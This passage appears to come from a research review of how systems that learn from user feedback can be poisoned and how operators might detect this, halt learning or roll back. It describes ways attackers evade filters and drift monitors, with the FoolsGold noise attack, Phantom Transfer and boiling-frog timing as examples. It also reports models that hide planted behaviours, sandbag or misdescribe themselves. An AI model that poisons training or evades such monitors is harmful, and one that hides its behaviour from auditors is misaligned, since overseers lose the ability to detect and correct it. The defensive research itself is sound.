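Filters can also give accounts more weight as they build up a good record. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also mentions systems that limit how many new participants can join in each round of training. Both measures slow down a group that creates its accounts just before an attack. But weighting accounts by their record also reduces the influence of honest newcomers, and attackers can build a good record before they attack.

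### Accounts that act alike

An operator may be able to detect coordinated accounts that each look normal by comparing them with each other. Researchers have mostly studied this in federated learning. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) introduced FoolsGold, a method that gives less weight to participants whose changes to the shared model are too similar. Sybil accounts share an aim, so their changes should be more alike than those of independent users. FoolsGold does not need an honest majority, and in its original tests it worked even when Sybils outnumbered honest participants.

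A recent test found a way around it. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, simulated ten hospitals that jointly trained a model to predict which patients would die in hospital. They measured how well the model ranked patients by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With FoolsGold and no attack, the model scored 0.889. When five to fifteen fake hospitals all sent the same random changes, FoolsGold ignored them and the model scored 0.888.

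Five fakes were enough to defeat FoolsGold once each added its own random noise. The fakes then differed from each other more than the real hospitals did, because the real hospitals were all learning from similar patients, so FoolsGold treated the real hospitals as Sybils. Within 16 rounds the fakes had all the weight, and the score fell to 0.464, slightly worse than guessing. Smaller amounts of noise did not work, even with ten fakes, so an attacker would need to know roughly how alike the honest participants are.

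Defences that assume an honest majority failed in other cases. Taking the median of the hospitals' changes worked well against five fake participants that trained on real records with the outcomes reversed, scoring 0.883. It scored 0.186 against ten, which made up half of all participants. FoolsGold still scored 0.892 against ten, because fakes that share a goal and add no noise are easy to recognise.

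Tertulino and colleagues therefore tried admitting only hospitals that a licensing authority had approved. This kept out every fake hospital but did not stop approved ones from misbehaving. When the two largest reversed their own data, the average score fell to 0.411 with plain averaging and stayed at 0.893 with the median. A coordinated group of real users would also pass such a check, so the operator would have to rely on the group being a minority. The group may well be a minority of all users but a majority of those who use one obscure programming library.

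Comparing accounts also takes more computation as their number grows. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes that FoolsGold compares every participant with every other. The number of pairs rises from 45 for ten hospitals to about 500 billion for a million accounts. An operator could compare only the accounts that voted on the same subject, which would mean about two million pairs for 2,000 accounts.

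### Honest users who look like attackers

Honest users can also agree more often than chance would explain, for example when a new version of a library makes old suggestions wrong, or when they encourage each other on a forum. A filter that looks for accounts acting alike would flag these users.

Filters that look for disagreement have the opposite problem. They tend to remove people with unusual needs or views. In the test with helpers and trolls, every honest user gave the correct label, so the test couldn't measure this. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that real ratings often have no correct label. Suppose speakers of a minority dialect honestly disagree with the model on half their votes, while other users disagree on 10%. A filter that removes everyone who disagrees on more than 40% would remove most of the dialect's speakers if they vote often, and the model would then learn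 even less about how they write.

AI companies have filtered paid raters in different ways. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that in early work, OpenAI selected raters partly by agreement, while Anthropic did not and banned only a small number whose work was very poor. Anthropic's approach keeps more minority views, but it would also let in more attackers if the raters were anonymous users.

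Choosing whose judgement counts can change a model greatly even if everyone is honest. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) used existing ratings of chatbot safety from 104 people. They selected three ratings per person and three per chatbot answer, and kept the balance of men and women the same. In one version, they used past ratings to pick people likely to call a particular answer unsafe. A model trained on the selected ratings flagged 72% of new answers as unsafe, compared with 16% when the selection ignored past ratings. In a second split of the data, the figure rose only from 0% to 5%.

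Liu and colleagues studied a person who steers the selection on purpose. But a filter also uses past votes to choose whose current votes count, so it could accidentally shift a model in a similar way. Assigning answers to raters at random would avoid this and stop a group from concentrating its votes on one subject. It would not work for ordinary feedback, where users rate the answers to their own requests.

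### Filters that read the training text

An operator can look for signs of poison in the text, regardless of who sent it. RONI, the earlier spam defence, is too slow for large models. Newer filters look for unusual text or ask a language model to judge each example.

Filters that choose which users to learn from have done poorly in recent tests. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack that makes a model reveal private training data. It tested three detectors of unusual text, and a language model that rated quality, on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 ordinary mathematics problems. Most versions of these filters found none of the poisoned examples, and the best version missed more than half of them.

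Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, designed poison that looks normal. They told one language model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary requests. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or seemed favourable to it. One answer that was left explained an API (a way for programs to communicate) as "A software intermediary." Yet other models trained on the remaining answers often named the chosen subject when asked for their favourite country, religion or leader.

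In this study, a check for unusual word frequencies and a language model acting as judge each caught every example in a dataset with a crude trigger word. But neither caught more than 6% of the new poison, about the same rate at which they flagged clean data, even when the judge was told exactly how the attack worked and which subject it promoted. Having another model reword every answer weakened the attack but did not stop it. After training on the reworded data, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite religion in 44% of answers, compared with 64% when the defence only removed a random tenth of the examples.

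A group of ordinary users would find this attack hard to copy. Draganov and colleagues usually poisoned all of the training data, and found that success depended on the poison's share of the data, not the number of poisoned examples. A group that supplied 1% of the data would probably achieve little. The attackers also wrote the answers, which people who rate a chatbot can't do. A company that buys training data from one supplier has more reason to worry. The attack was meant to change the model's preferences, not make it useless, and the researchers did not test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

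Even a very good filter may fail if a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, however large the training set. Banerjee and Aarne start from the finding that 250 documents, about 287,000 tokens, can plant a backdoor. If a filter catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker needs a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. That would still be only 0.0003% of the 100 trillion tokens used to train a very large model.

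A similar calculation for votes is less discouraging, because each extra vote takes some effort. If an attack needs 200 votes to get past a filter that catches 90% of the group's votes, the group has to cast 2,000. But if the same filter wrongly rejects 5% of a million honest votes, the operator loses 50,000 honest votes to stop 1,800 bad ones, and the attack still works.

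## Tests of ways to detect that a model has gone out of bounds

If some poison gets past every filter, the operator can still try to detect it by comparing the newly trained model with an anchor, monitoring the incoming data and the model's errors for change, or asking the model to describe its own behaviour. Researchers have tested methods of each kind, but not on a model that was learning from the public at the time.

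### Comparing a new version with an anchor

Bursztein recommends building a "golden dataset", a curated set of attacks and normal content, and launching a new filter only if it classifies that set correctly. Cursor's release gate works similarly. Bursztein also suggests a dark launch, in which the company runs the old and new versions on live traffic and compares their outputs, but shows users only the old one's. He bases this advice on experience and gives no figures on how many attacks either check has caught.

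A fixed test set can easily miss narrow damage. Suppose the set has 2,000 coding tasks, of which a good model solves 80%, and two of the tasks use a certain library. If poison makes the model fail both, the score drops by at most 0.1 percentage points. Replacing all the tasks with others of the same kind would typically move the score by about 0.9 points by chance, so nobody would investigate a drop of 0.1.

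A dark launch covers far more requests, but the overall rate of changed answers can still hide the damage. Suppose both versions answer the same million requests, 1,000 of which concern the library, and an ordinary update changes 10% of all answers. If poison changes 60% of the answers about the library, the overall rate rises only from 10% to 10.05%. The increase is obvious if answers about the library are counted separately, because the number changed rises from about 100 to 600.

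The operator therefore has to count by topic and choose the right topics in advance. Counting by topic also produces false alarms. With 10,000 topics and a threshold that an unpoisoned topic crosses one time in 1,000, the check would wrongly flag about ten topics at every update. A changed answer may also be a better one, so somebody still has to check a sample by hand.

Damage that appears only under a rare condition is harder still to find. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) argue in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* that no fixed set of tests can reliably uncover it, because there are too many possible conditions. If the condition occurs in one request in 10,000, a random sample of 2,000 requests has an 82% chance of missing it.

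This problem is less serious for availability attacks than for backdoors. An attack that is meant to make a product useless has to affect requests that people really make, so a large enough dark launch will include some of them. (The exception is an attack set to begin on a later date, like the one Kaspersky's researchers tried on their own spam filter.)

Language models also answer the same request differently from one attempt to the next. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that asking harmfully trained models each question ten times produced harmful answers to more questions than asking once. If a model misbehaves on 5% of attempts at a task, ten attempts have about a 40% chance of revealing it, compared with 5% for a single attempt.

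### Drift detectors and fake drift

A drift detector monitors the stream of data instead of the finished model. Some detectors track how often the model is wrong about new examples, and others compare a window of recent data with an older one. At a first threshold, the detector issues a warning and the system starts storing recent examples. At a second threshold, the detector declares drift and the system replaces the model with one trained on the stored examples. This is the right response to an innocent change, but during an attack it trains the new model on data that includes the poison.

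*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes several ways to exploit how a system responds to drift, a change in the data it learns from. An attacker can fake a drift so that the system discards a good model, or send contradictory examples during a real one so that the system fails to adapt. Strange examples can also waste the time of the experts who label data, since systems often send these experts whatever looks new.

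One study tested five standard detectors on 12 streams of between 1 million and 9.6 million examples. One attack changed the labels of 5% to 25% of the examples at random. The other inserted 10 to 100 clusters of 250 fake examples, and each cluster looked like a coherent new pattern. The second attack did much more damage, although even 100 clusters made up no more than about 2.5% of any stream. With every standard detector, the classifier eventually did worse than random guessing.

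Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct incoming examples from a compressed version of them. If the network gets worse at this, the data has probably changed. To protect the network from poison, its training gives less weight to examples that differ greatly from the rest, and it can switch off inputs that look like noise. Averaged over the 12 streams, its robustness score was 0.82 with changed labels and 0.75 with fake clusters, compared with 0.66 and 0.46 for the best standard detector. (The published formula for this score would make higher values worse, but the results only make sense if higher is better.)

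These results measure how accurate the classifier stayed. They don't include how often each detector raised a false alarm or missed a real change. An operator would need to know both rates before letting a detector stop anything. The attacks were simulated, and the attacker did not adapt to the new detector.

Korycki and Krawczyk assume that a genuine change becomes steadily more common in the stream, while an attack comes and goes and stays small. A patient group that adds a few more accounts every week would therefore look genuine, and a new version of a library released overnight might at first look like an attack. The detector relies on an informed guess about how attackers behave, because the data alone can't show whether a change is genuine.

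### Alarms that stay reliable however often someone checks them

An ordinary statistical test is designed to be used once, but a monitor runs all the time. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a test with a false-alarm rate of 10% and repeated it whenever a new result came in. The chance of at least one false alarm quickly rose above 10%.

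Conformal test martingales avoid this by treating monitoring as a series of fair bets:

1. Score each new example by how well it fits the model's predictions.
2. Turn the score into a number p, which is roughly the share of examples so far that fit worse. If nothing has changed, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
3. Start with a stake of 1 and bet that p will be low, for example by multiplying the stake by 0.5/√p each time.
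4. Raise the alarm if the stake ever reaches 100.

While the stream stays the same, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the bets are fair. Someone who makes only fair bets has at most a 1% chance of ever turning 1 into 100, however long they play. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%.

The method can also detect a change that no single example reveals. An example with a p of 0.16 is unremarkable, since about one in six fits that badly or worse. It multiplies the stake by only 1.25, but 21 such examples in a row bring the stake to 108. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) recommends these martingales for judging a stream as a whole rather than single observations. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) proposes them as a signal that a model needs retraining, and the stake there climbed to about 10⁷⁰ after a sudden change.

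The martingales rarely detected gradual drifts in Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, and they behaved much the same whether the drift was harmless or harmful. They also missed changes that were present from the start, because the data was consistent with itself. Even when 100 clean examples came first, they detected a sudden shift in only a small fraction of 50 runs, although the shift lowered the model's accuracy by more than 10 points. The stake can also fall again once the changed data has become the "new normal". A boiling frog attack would benefit from all of these weaknesses.

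### A full procedure for tracking errors

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead compare the model's error rate with a fixed standard, and raise an alarm only if it has become worse by more than a set tolerance. The operator first chooses the tolerance and a total chance of a false alarm, δ, and splits δ into δ₁ and δ₂. The procedure then has three steps.

First, test the model on n trusted examples before release and calculate an upper bound on its true error rate:

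U = (observed error rate) + √( ln(1/δ₁) / 2n ).

Second, after release, obtain the correct answer for each new case (or for a random sample of cases) and keep updating a lower bound on the current error rate. After t results it is

L = (weighted average error so far) − ( ln(1/δ₂) + Σλᵢ²/8 ) / Σλᵢ.

The weight λᵢ of result i is the smaller of 1 and √( 8 ln(1/δ₂) / (i·ln(i + 1)) ). The weights shrink slowly so that the bound can keep getting tighter as results come in. The bound is valid at every moment, not just at one chosen in advance, for much the same reason that someone making fair bets rarely turns 1 into 100, however long they play.

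Third, raise the alarm as soon as L is greater than U plus the tolerance.

If both bounds hold, L is at most the current error rate and U is at least the original one. So if the error rate has risen by no more than the tolerance, there is no alarm. A false alarm therefore requires one of the bounds to fail. The upper bound fails with probability at most δ₁, and the lower bound fails at any point with probability at most δ₂, so the probability of a false alarm is at most δ.

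Take a coding assistant that gave bad answers to 20% of 10,000 trusted tasks. With δ at 5%, split evenly, U is 21.4%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm goes off when L passes 26.4%. If poisoning raises the true error rate to 30%, and the observed rate matches it, the bound develops like this:

| Checked answers since release | Lower bound on the error rate | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.9% | No |
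| 4,000 | 26.5% | Yes |
| 10,000 | 27.5% | Yes |

The alarm comes after about 3,700 checked answers. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds that account for how much the errors vary raise the alarm sooner. When the error rate keeps changing after release, they use another bound, which has to be calculated numerically.

In one test, they trained a network on clean handwritten digits and then showed it distorted ones, tolerating up to 10 percentage points of additional error. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently raise the error rate beyond that limit. Moving the digits within the image did, although a person could still read them easily. In a test on photographs with three densities of artificial fog, only the densest consistently caused significant harm. An alarm meant to detect any change in the images could correctly have gone off in all of these cases.

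The main difficulty in testing a system that learns from its users is getting the correct answers. Users' reactions can't be relied on for this, because attackers supply some of them. Paid reviewers would have to check about 122,000 answers a week if each of Cursor's 33 weekly releases required 3,700. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) adapts the approach to cases where correct answers are missing. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) aims to detect harm faster at the same false-alarm rate. Any substitute for correct answers must also be protected from attackers.

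A long good record also delays the alarm when the monitor tracks a plain average of all errors since release. If an assistant has an error rate of 20% over its first 100,000 answers and 40% from then on, the average takes about another 47,000 answers to pass 26.4%. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that an operator can start a fresh test at every new result and act on the first test that raises an alarm. This weakens the guarantee, because false alarms will eventually happen. The average wait for one is at least 1/δ results, so an operator who wants that wait to be at least 100,000 results would set δ to 0.001%.

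The proof also covers only a single fixed model, which is a problem when the model changes every five hours. The operator could restart the procedure for each release, but with δ at 5% and about 1,750 releases a year, that would allow up to 88 false alarms annually.

### Asking the model about itself

A language model can answer questions about its own behaviour, which costs much less than reviewing thousands of its answers. But there is a simple argument that a poisoned model's answers are worthless:

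1. A model judges its own behaviour by standards it learned in training.
2. Poison that makes the behaviour worse also changes those standards, so that the new behaviour meets them.
3. The model has no unchanged standards to fall back on when someone asks about its behaviour.
4. Therefore, a poisoned model will approve of itself however badly it behaves.

A model's standards almost certainly come from its training, but it is much less clear that they must change along with its behaviour. A poisoned update may contain only a few thousand examples, whereas the model has already learned from an enormous amount of text about what people consider harmful or useless. The argument also applies only to the model's judgments of its behaviour. If a model accurately reports that it leaves security checks out of its code, the operator can decide whether that is acceptable.

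Experiments have tested whether a model's standards and behaviour change together. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) describes earlier work in which Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code or take risky decisions. The models could later describe these tendencies, though nobody had described them to the models. Vaugrante and colleagues then trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model harmful in general, an effect called emergent misalignment.

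The models rated themselves on a scale from 0 (for example "harmless" or "honest") to 1 ("harmful" or "dishonest"). Their average rating was 0.04 before the bad training, 0.53 after it, and 0.19 after further training on correct examples. The models evidently still used "harmful" in its ordinary sense and applied it to themselves, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts.

The models' self-ratings were less reliable after the repair. Among the models trained on trivia, further training lowered the self-rating from 0.62 to 0.14, but measured harmfulness only from 0.71 to 0.43. The gap came mainly from the two smaller models. An operator who relied on their self-ratings would have thought the repair had worked much better than it did.

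Weckauff and colleagues found a more serious failure. They trained versions of Qwen 2.5, a model with 32 billion weights, on six kinds of bad advice or code. They then showed each version descriptions of a well-behaved AI system and a badly behaved one, and asked which was more like itself.

| Training data | Chose the badly behaved system | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
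| Risky financial advice, extreme sports, bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

Three of the six harmful models therefore described themselves as well behaved every time. This fits the argument's conclusion, but poisoned standards don't seem to be the cause. When the model trained on insecure code had to pick out its own answer from a pair, it identified 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its harmful ones. If its training had taught it to treat harmful answers as acceptable, we would not expect it to reject them as its own. It seems more likely that the training changed the model's behaviour without changing its assessment of itself. A preliminary look at the models' internal activity supports this explanation, suggesting that they encode harmful behaviour and self-assessment separately.

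The three models called themselves well behaved when asked to choose between two descriptions, so that question alone would not have alerted an operator. But they scored between 0.28 and 0.41 on a graded self-assessment, compared with 0.04 for the original model. An operator who tracked that score from version to version would have seen a large jump and might have become suspicious.

### Training a model to report what it has learned

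Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, also tried to make models' reports more accurate. They gave hundreds of copies of a model known habits, such as downplaying fire risks, then trained one small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that made each copy describe its habit. When attached to a new copy of the same model, the adapter should make that copy describe habits that nobody has listed.

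They tested the adapter on *AuditBench*, a collection by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) of 56 models with hidden behaviours, trained not to confess when asked. An AI investigator that could use the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The investigator had ten guesses per model and needed only one to be correct. In another test, nine models had learned from encrypted training data to comply with encrypted harmful requests. The adapter's reports led to the right answer in 57.8% of runs, with five guesses per run.

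False alarms are the main weakness. When Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two models that deliberately underperformed, 33.0% of the answers mentioned something like deliberate underperformance. So did 15.8% of the answers from similar models that did not underperform. The adapter also often led models to report habits used in its training when they had none of them.

The adapter revealed two planted behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers when the model acquired them after the adapter's training, but in 8% and 10% when the model already had them during that training. An operator of a continually learning model should therefore train such an adapter on an early checkpoint that the operator trusts to be free of poison.

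Kutsyk and Zieliński make a separate adapter for each model they check. They measure how the model's internal activity on its latest training data differs from its activity on ordinary requests, then train the adapter to keep that difference active while the model answers questions about itself. In a test with seven hidden behaviours and one clean model, they asked 100 questions five times each and counted a hit if any of the five answers described the right behaviour. Their method scored hits on 66% of questions, compared with 39% for the older adapter of Shenoy and colleagues. With their method, 29% of all answers described a behaviour the model did not have, compared with 59% with the older adapter.

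The reports did more than repeat the training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński checked one model at several points while it was learning to answer in French whenever a certain code appeared. It had seen such examples from the start, but the hit rate stayed at 8% or less until the model began to follow the rule reliably, then rose above 50%.

This method would be harder to use on a pipeline that learns from the public. In the seven datasets with hidden behaviours, 30% to 100% of the examples demonstrated the behaviour. If an attacker supplied 1% of the data, the difference in the model's activity would mostly reflect what honest users had taught it. The operator would probably have to identify a suspicious group of accounts first and test their data separately.

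Models are worst at reporting the triggers of backdoors. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked two poisoned models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, to name their own triggers. They scored how much the best guess overlapped with the real trigger on a scale from 0 to 1, and both models scored 0. After extra training designed to teach the models to work backwards from a harmful answer to its cause, the scores rose to only 0.02 and 0.04, even with 200 guesses.

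Reinforcement learning worked far better. The model proposed a trigger, a program attached it to ten harmful requests, and the model earned a reward if it then complied. After a while it suddenly began to name the right trigger. This method is perhaps closer to a guided search than to self-knowledge, and the operator has to know what kind of bad behaviour to look for. For example, an operator who suspected that users had taught a model to refuse legal questions could reward the model for finding requests it wrongly refuses, though nobody seems to have tried this.

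A model's internal activity may be better evidence than its answers. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers disturbed the internal activity of eight models and asked the models about it. No model's reports distinguished a real disturbance from a sham one, although the real disturbance left a clear internal trace in the two models the researchers examined directly. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that accurate self-reports leave a recognisable pattern inside a model, at least in a restricted setting. If this holds more widely, an operator could use the pattern to judge whether to believe a model's report.

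Models can report on their own internal activity with few false alarms, but this may depend on training that poisoned feedback can alter. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models noticed a concept planted in their internal activity. Production models almost never claimed to notice something when nothing had been planted. Some versions whose later training put less emphasis on honesty and harmlessness often gave such false alarms. Users' feedback would alter a model at that same late stage of training.

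### How many alarms would be real

A detector that looks accurate in a test can still give mostly false alarms in use, because poisoned updates are probably rare. A model updated every five hours gets about 1,750 updates a year. If 1 in 500 is poisoned, that is 3.5 poisoned updates a year. A detector that catches 90% of those and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean updates would give about 3 true alarms and 17 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be real.

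The false-alarm rate matters much more here than the share of attacks caught. The last row of this table uses the rates from the test on underperforming models, with each decision based on a single answer. Asking many times and comparing the totals should work better.

| Poisoned updates caught | Clean updates flagged | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
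| 90% | 0.1% | 3 | 2 | 64% |
| 90% | 1% | 3 | 17 | 15% |
| 33% | 15.8% | 1 | 276 | 0.4% |

The 1 in 500 figure is invented, and nobody knows the true rate. If the true rate were 1 in 5,000, fewer than 2% of the first detector's alarms would be real.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. If the operator acts only when another detector with the same 90% and 1% rates also raises an alarm, and the two err independently, 94% of the remaining alarms are real. But a legitimate change, such as a new version of a library, could easily set off both a drift detector and a comparison with an old checkpoint. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, only about 24% of the remaining alarms are real. A test on trusted tasks complements a drift detector better than a second drift detector would, because a change in what users ask for does not affect the tasks.

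Even at 15%, the alarms could be useful, because twenty a year is few enough for staff to investigate each one by hand. But if an investigation takes two days and the system keeps learning in the meantime, it will release nine more versions before anyone knows whether the alarm was real.

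## Halting, rolling back and repairing a poisoned system

Staff can rarely investigate an alarm within one five-hour cycle, so the operator has to decide in advance what the system will do during the investigation. The mildest response is to quarantine suspicious data, which means holding it back while training continues on the rest. Stronger responses are freezing learning, rolling back to an earlier checkpoint, restricting service and withdrawing the system.

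### What each response costs

A workable plan gives each response its own trigger and settles who may end it. It might look like this:

| Response | Trigger | What it protects | What it costs | Who may restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine data | Feedback on one topic changes suddenly, or a group of accounts agrees too well | The next version | Some honest feedback, and slower learning on that topic | Staff on duty, after checking a sample |
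| Freeze learning | An update fails the release gate, or the suspicious data is too widespread to separate | All later versions | Users wait for improvements | Staff who have found the cause |
| Roll back | The current version does worse than the anchor on trusted tasks | Users, from damage since the checkpoint | Honest improvements since the checkpoint | The same staff, once they have closed the gap that let the poison in |
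| Restrict service | Trusted tests show damage in one language or feature | People who would have relied on that feature | The feature | The feature's owner, after new trusted tests |
| Withdraw the system | The system is unusable or dangerous, and no earlier version is known to be sound | All users | The whole product | A senior manager outside the team that trains the model |

The cheaper a response is, the less certain the operator needs to be before using it. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, B the harm that the response would prevent if it is, and C the cost of responding to a false alarm. Responding pays on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

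p > C / (B + C).

Suppose B is 20, and the loss from a false alarm is 1 with quarantine, 3 with a freeze and 100 with withdrawal. Quarantine is then worthwhile if more than 5% of alarms are real, a freeze if more than 13% are, and withdrawal only if more than 83% are. If about 15% of alarms are real, as with one of the detectors in the previous section, the operator should freeze learning at every alarm but never withdraw the product because of a single alarm.

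Freezing a model does little harm at first because the model keeps working. It misses the gains from live training, but these can be small: live training improved users' reactions to Composer by only 2–3%. Over time, though, a frozen model goes out of date. If 80% of a coding assistant's answers were good, and that share fell by half a percentage point a week as libraries changed, it would take 20 weeks to reach its break-even point of 70%.

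A rollback removes poison from the weights only if the operator still has a checkpoint from before the attack. An operator who keeps the last 100 versions of a model that updates every five hours can go back about three weeks. If a boiling frog attack takes a month to set off an alarm, all 100 versions contain some of the poison. Keeping one extra checkpoint a week for a year would solve this and would require storing 52 more files.

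### Automatic stops in aircraft, cars and markets

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

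Auto GCAS is an example of run time assurance, in which a simple mechanism, which engineers can check thoroughly, overrides a main controller that they can't. The main controller may be a person or a neural network. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a common design called Simplex, which combines a high-performance controller, a simpler one that guarantees safety, and a decision module that switches between them.

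This design suits a model that keeps changing. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety mechanism gets no harder to check as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't check it again when the main controller changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which applies Simplex to systems built on large general-purpose models, stresses that the fallback can do much less than the system it replaces. For a coding assistant, the fallback might be last month's model, or no suggestions in one programming language.

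The switch has to happen while the fallback can still help. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state where nothing has gone wrong yet, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the controller can keep it that way. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set but not the safe set. If its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs

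v² / 2a = 44.7² / 16 ≈ 125 metres

to stop, so an automatic brake has to act at least that far from the wall. A poisoned model can likewise be within its permitted error rate when the operator deletes the last clean checkpoint. A good trigger therefore depends on how far back the operator can still go, as well as on how the model performs today.

These mechanisms have a good record in aviation. Auto GCAS had saved ten pilots and nine F-16s by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin's count, according to Defence Blog. AIN (2026) reports that Garmin's Autoland, which can land a plane without a pilot, took control in service for the first time on 20 December 2025, when a small aircraft lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious, but chose to let the system land the plane.

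False stops are the main weakness. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the system that NASA had designed for small civilian aircraft. It prevented a crash in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated conditions, but on the recorded paths of more than 8,000 real flights, it would have intervened needlessly in over 30%. Many of these false activations happened near airports, for instance when a pilot touched down and took off again to practise landings.

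Engineers can suppress an aircraft's ground-proximity warnings near runways, where pilots fly low on purpose. The operator of a learning system could similarly mute its alarms for a few days after a software library releases a new version, because honest users' reactions change abruptly then. But attackers can read release announcements too, and would know when the alarms were muted.

An aircraft's altimeter readings don't come from attackers, but some of the user votes that train a language model may. Auto GCAS, which automatically pulls an aircraft up to avoid hitting the ground, can also use physics to predict the next few seconds of flight, whereas nobody can predict in the same way how a language model will respond to its next batch of votes. A pull-up takes seconds, but a frozen model may have to serve users for weeks, and engineers have not proved an old checkpoint safe in the way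 they can prove a simple flight controller safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the fallback is safe. For a coding assistant, that would mean running trusted tests on the old version before and during its return to service.

Handing control back is also difficult. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the fallback in traditional Simplex stays in control forever after a switch. Their version retrains the main controller and lets it take over again. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* describes switching back once the system is safe and stable. That condition works for a robot, but a frozen model always looks stable because the attackers' votes no longer change it, so the operator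 needs evidence that the cause of the switch is gone.

Automated vehicles have a closer equivalent of operating bounds. Companies specify the roads, weather and other conditions in which a car may drive itself, and a driverless car that leaves those conditions has to reach a safe stop on its own. How to stop safely depends on the situation. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. In December 2025, a power cut darkened many of the city's traffic lights, and a number of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Each stop may have been reasonable alone, but the same power cut caused them all. An operator that runs many products on one model would face a similar problem if a single alarm froze or withdrew all of them.

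Stock exchanges, by contrast, halt trading to give people time to think. US exchanges pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and close for the day if it falls 20%. They paused four times in March 2020. It is hard to say how much this helped, because nobody knows what prices would have done without the pauses. China tried a stricter rule in January 2016, with a pause at 5% and a close at 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and the regulator then suspended the rule. One explanation is that the rule made the falls worse because investors hurried to sell before a halt could stop them.

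A 15-minute trading halt can calm a market panic because honest traders use the time to find out what is going on, but poisoners can wait for a timed halt in learning to end. A halt in learning should therefore not expire on a timer unless the system resumes with stricter limits on whose feedback it uses.

### Setting off the stop on purpose

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars detected something abnormal and stopped, as their designers intended. A group that wants a learning system to fail can exploit the system's safeguards in the same way. The group doesn't have to hide its poisoned data, because it wants the operator to find the data and halt the system.

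Attackers could use Hu and Duan's task-to-task verification to block clean updates, because it discards both updates whenever two neighbours disagree. If every third update is poisoned, the verification discards each poisoned update along with the clean one before it, so only one update in three survives. If every second update is poisoned, each clean update is discarded with a poisoned neighbour and none survives. This happens even though the detector makes no mistakes. On a five-hour cycle, the attackers would reduce 33 updates a week to 11 with the first pattern and to none with the second.

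Stopping for human review can be even easier to exploit. If each alarm freezes learning for two days while staff investigate, attackers can keep the model from learning anything by poisoning only the first batch after each restart, about three batches a week. A group that wants to make an assistant useless for one programming language also succeeds if the operator responds by switching that language off.

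The best response is to freeze learning and keep serving an anchor version. The attackers can then stop the product from improving, but people can still use it. At the hypothetical rate of decline above, the operator has 20 weeks to find the attackers before the assistant is no longer worth using. The anchor must be good enough to serve to users, so a company whose anchor is a small test model can compare new versions with it but can't fall back on it.

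Staged responses also reduce the damage. An operator could quarantine both updates instead of discarding them, train a separate test model on each, and run both models on trusted tasks. If the results show which update is bad, the operator can return the clean one to training. An attacker who poisons every second update would then block half of the system's learning instead of all of it. But this takes extra computation, and the tests might miss a narrow attack.

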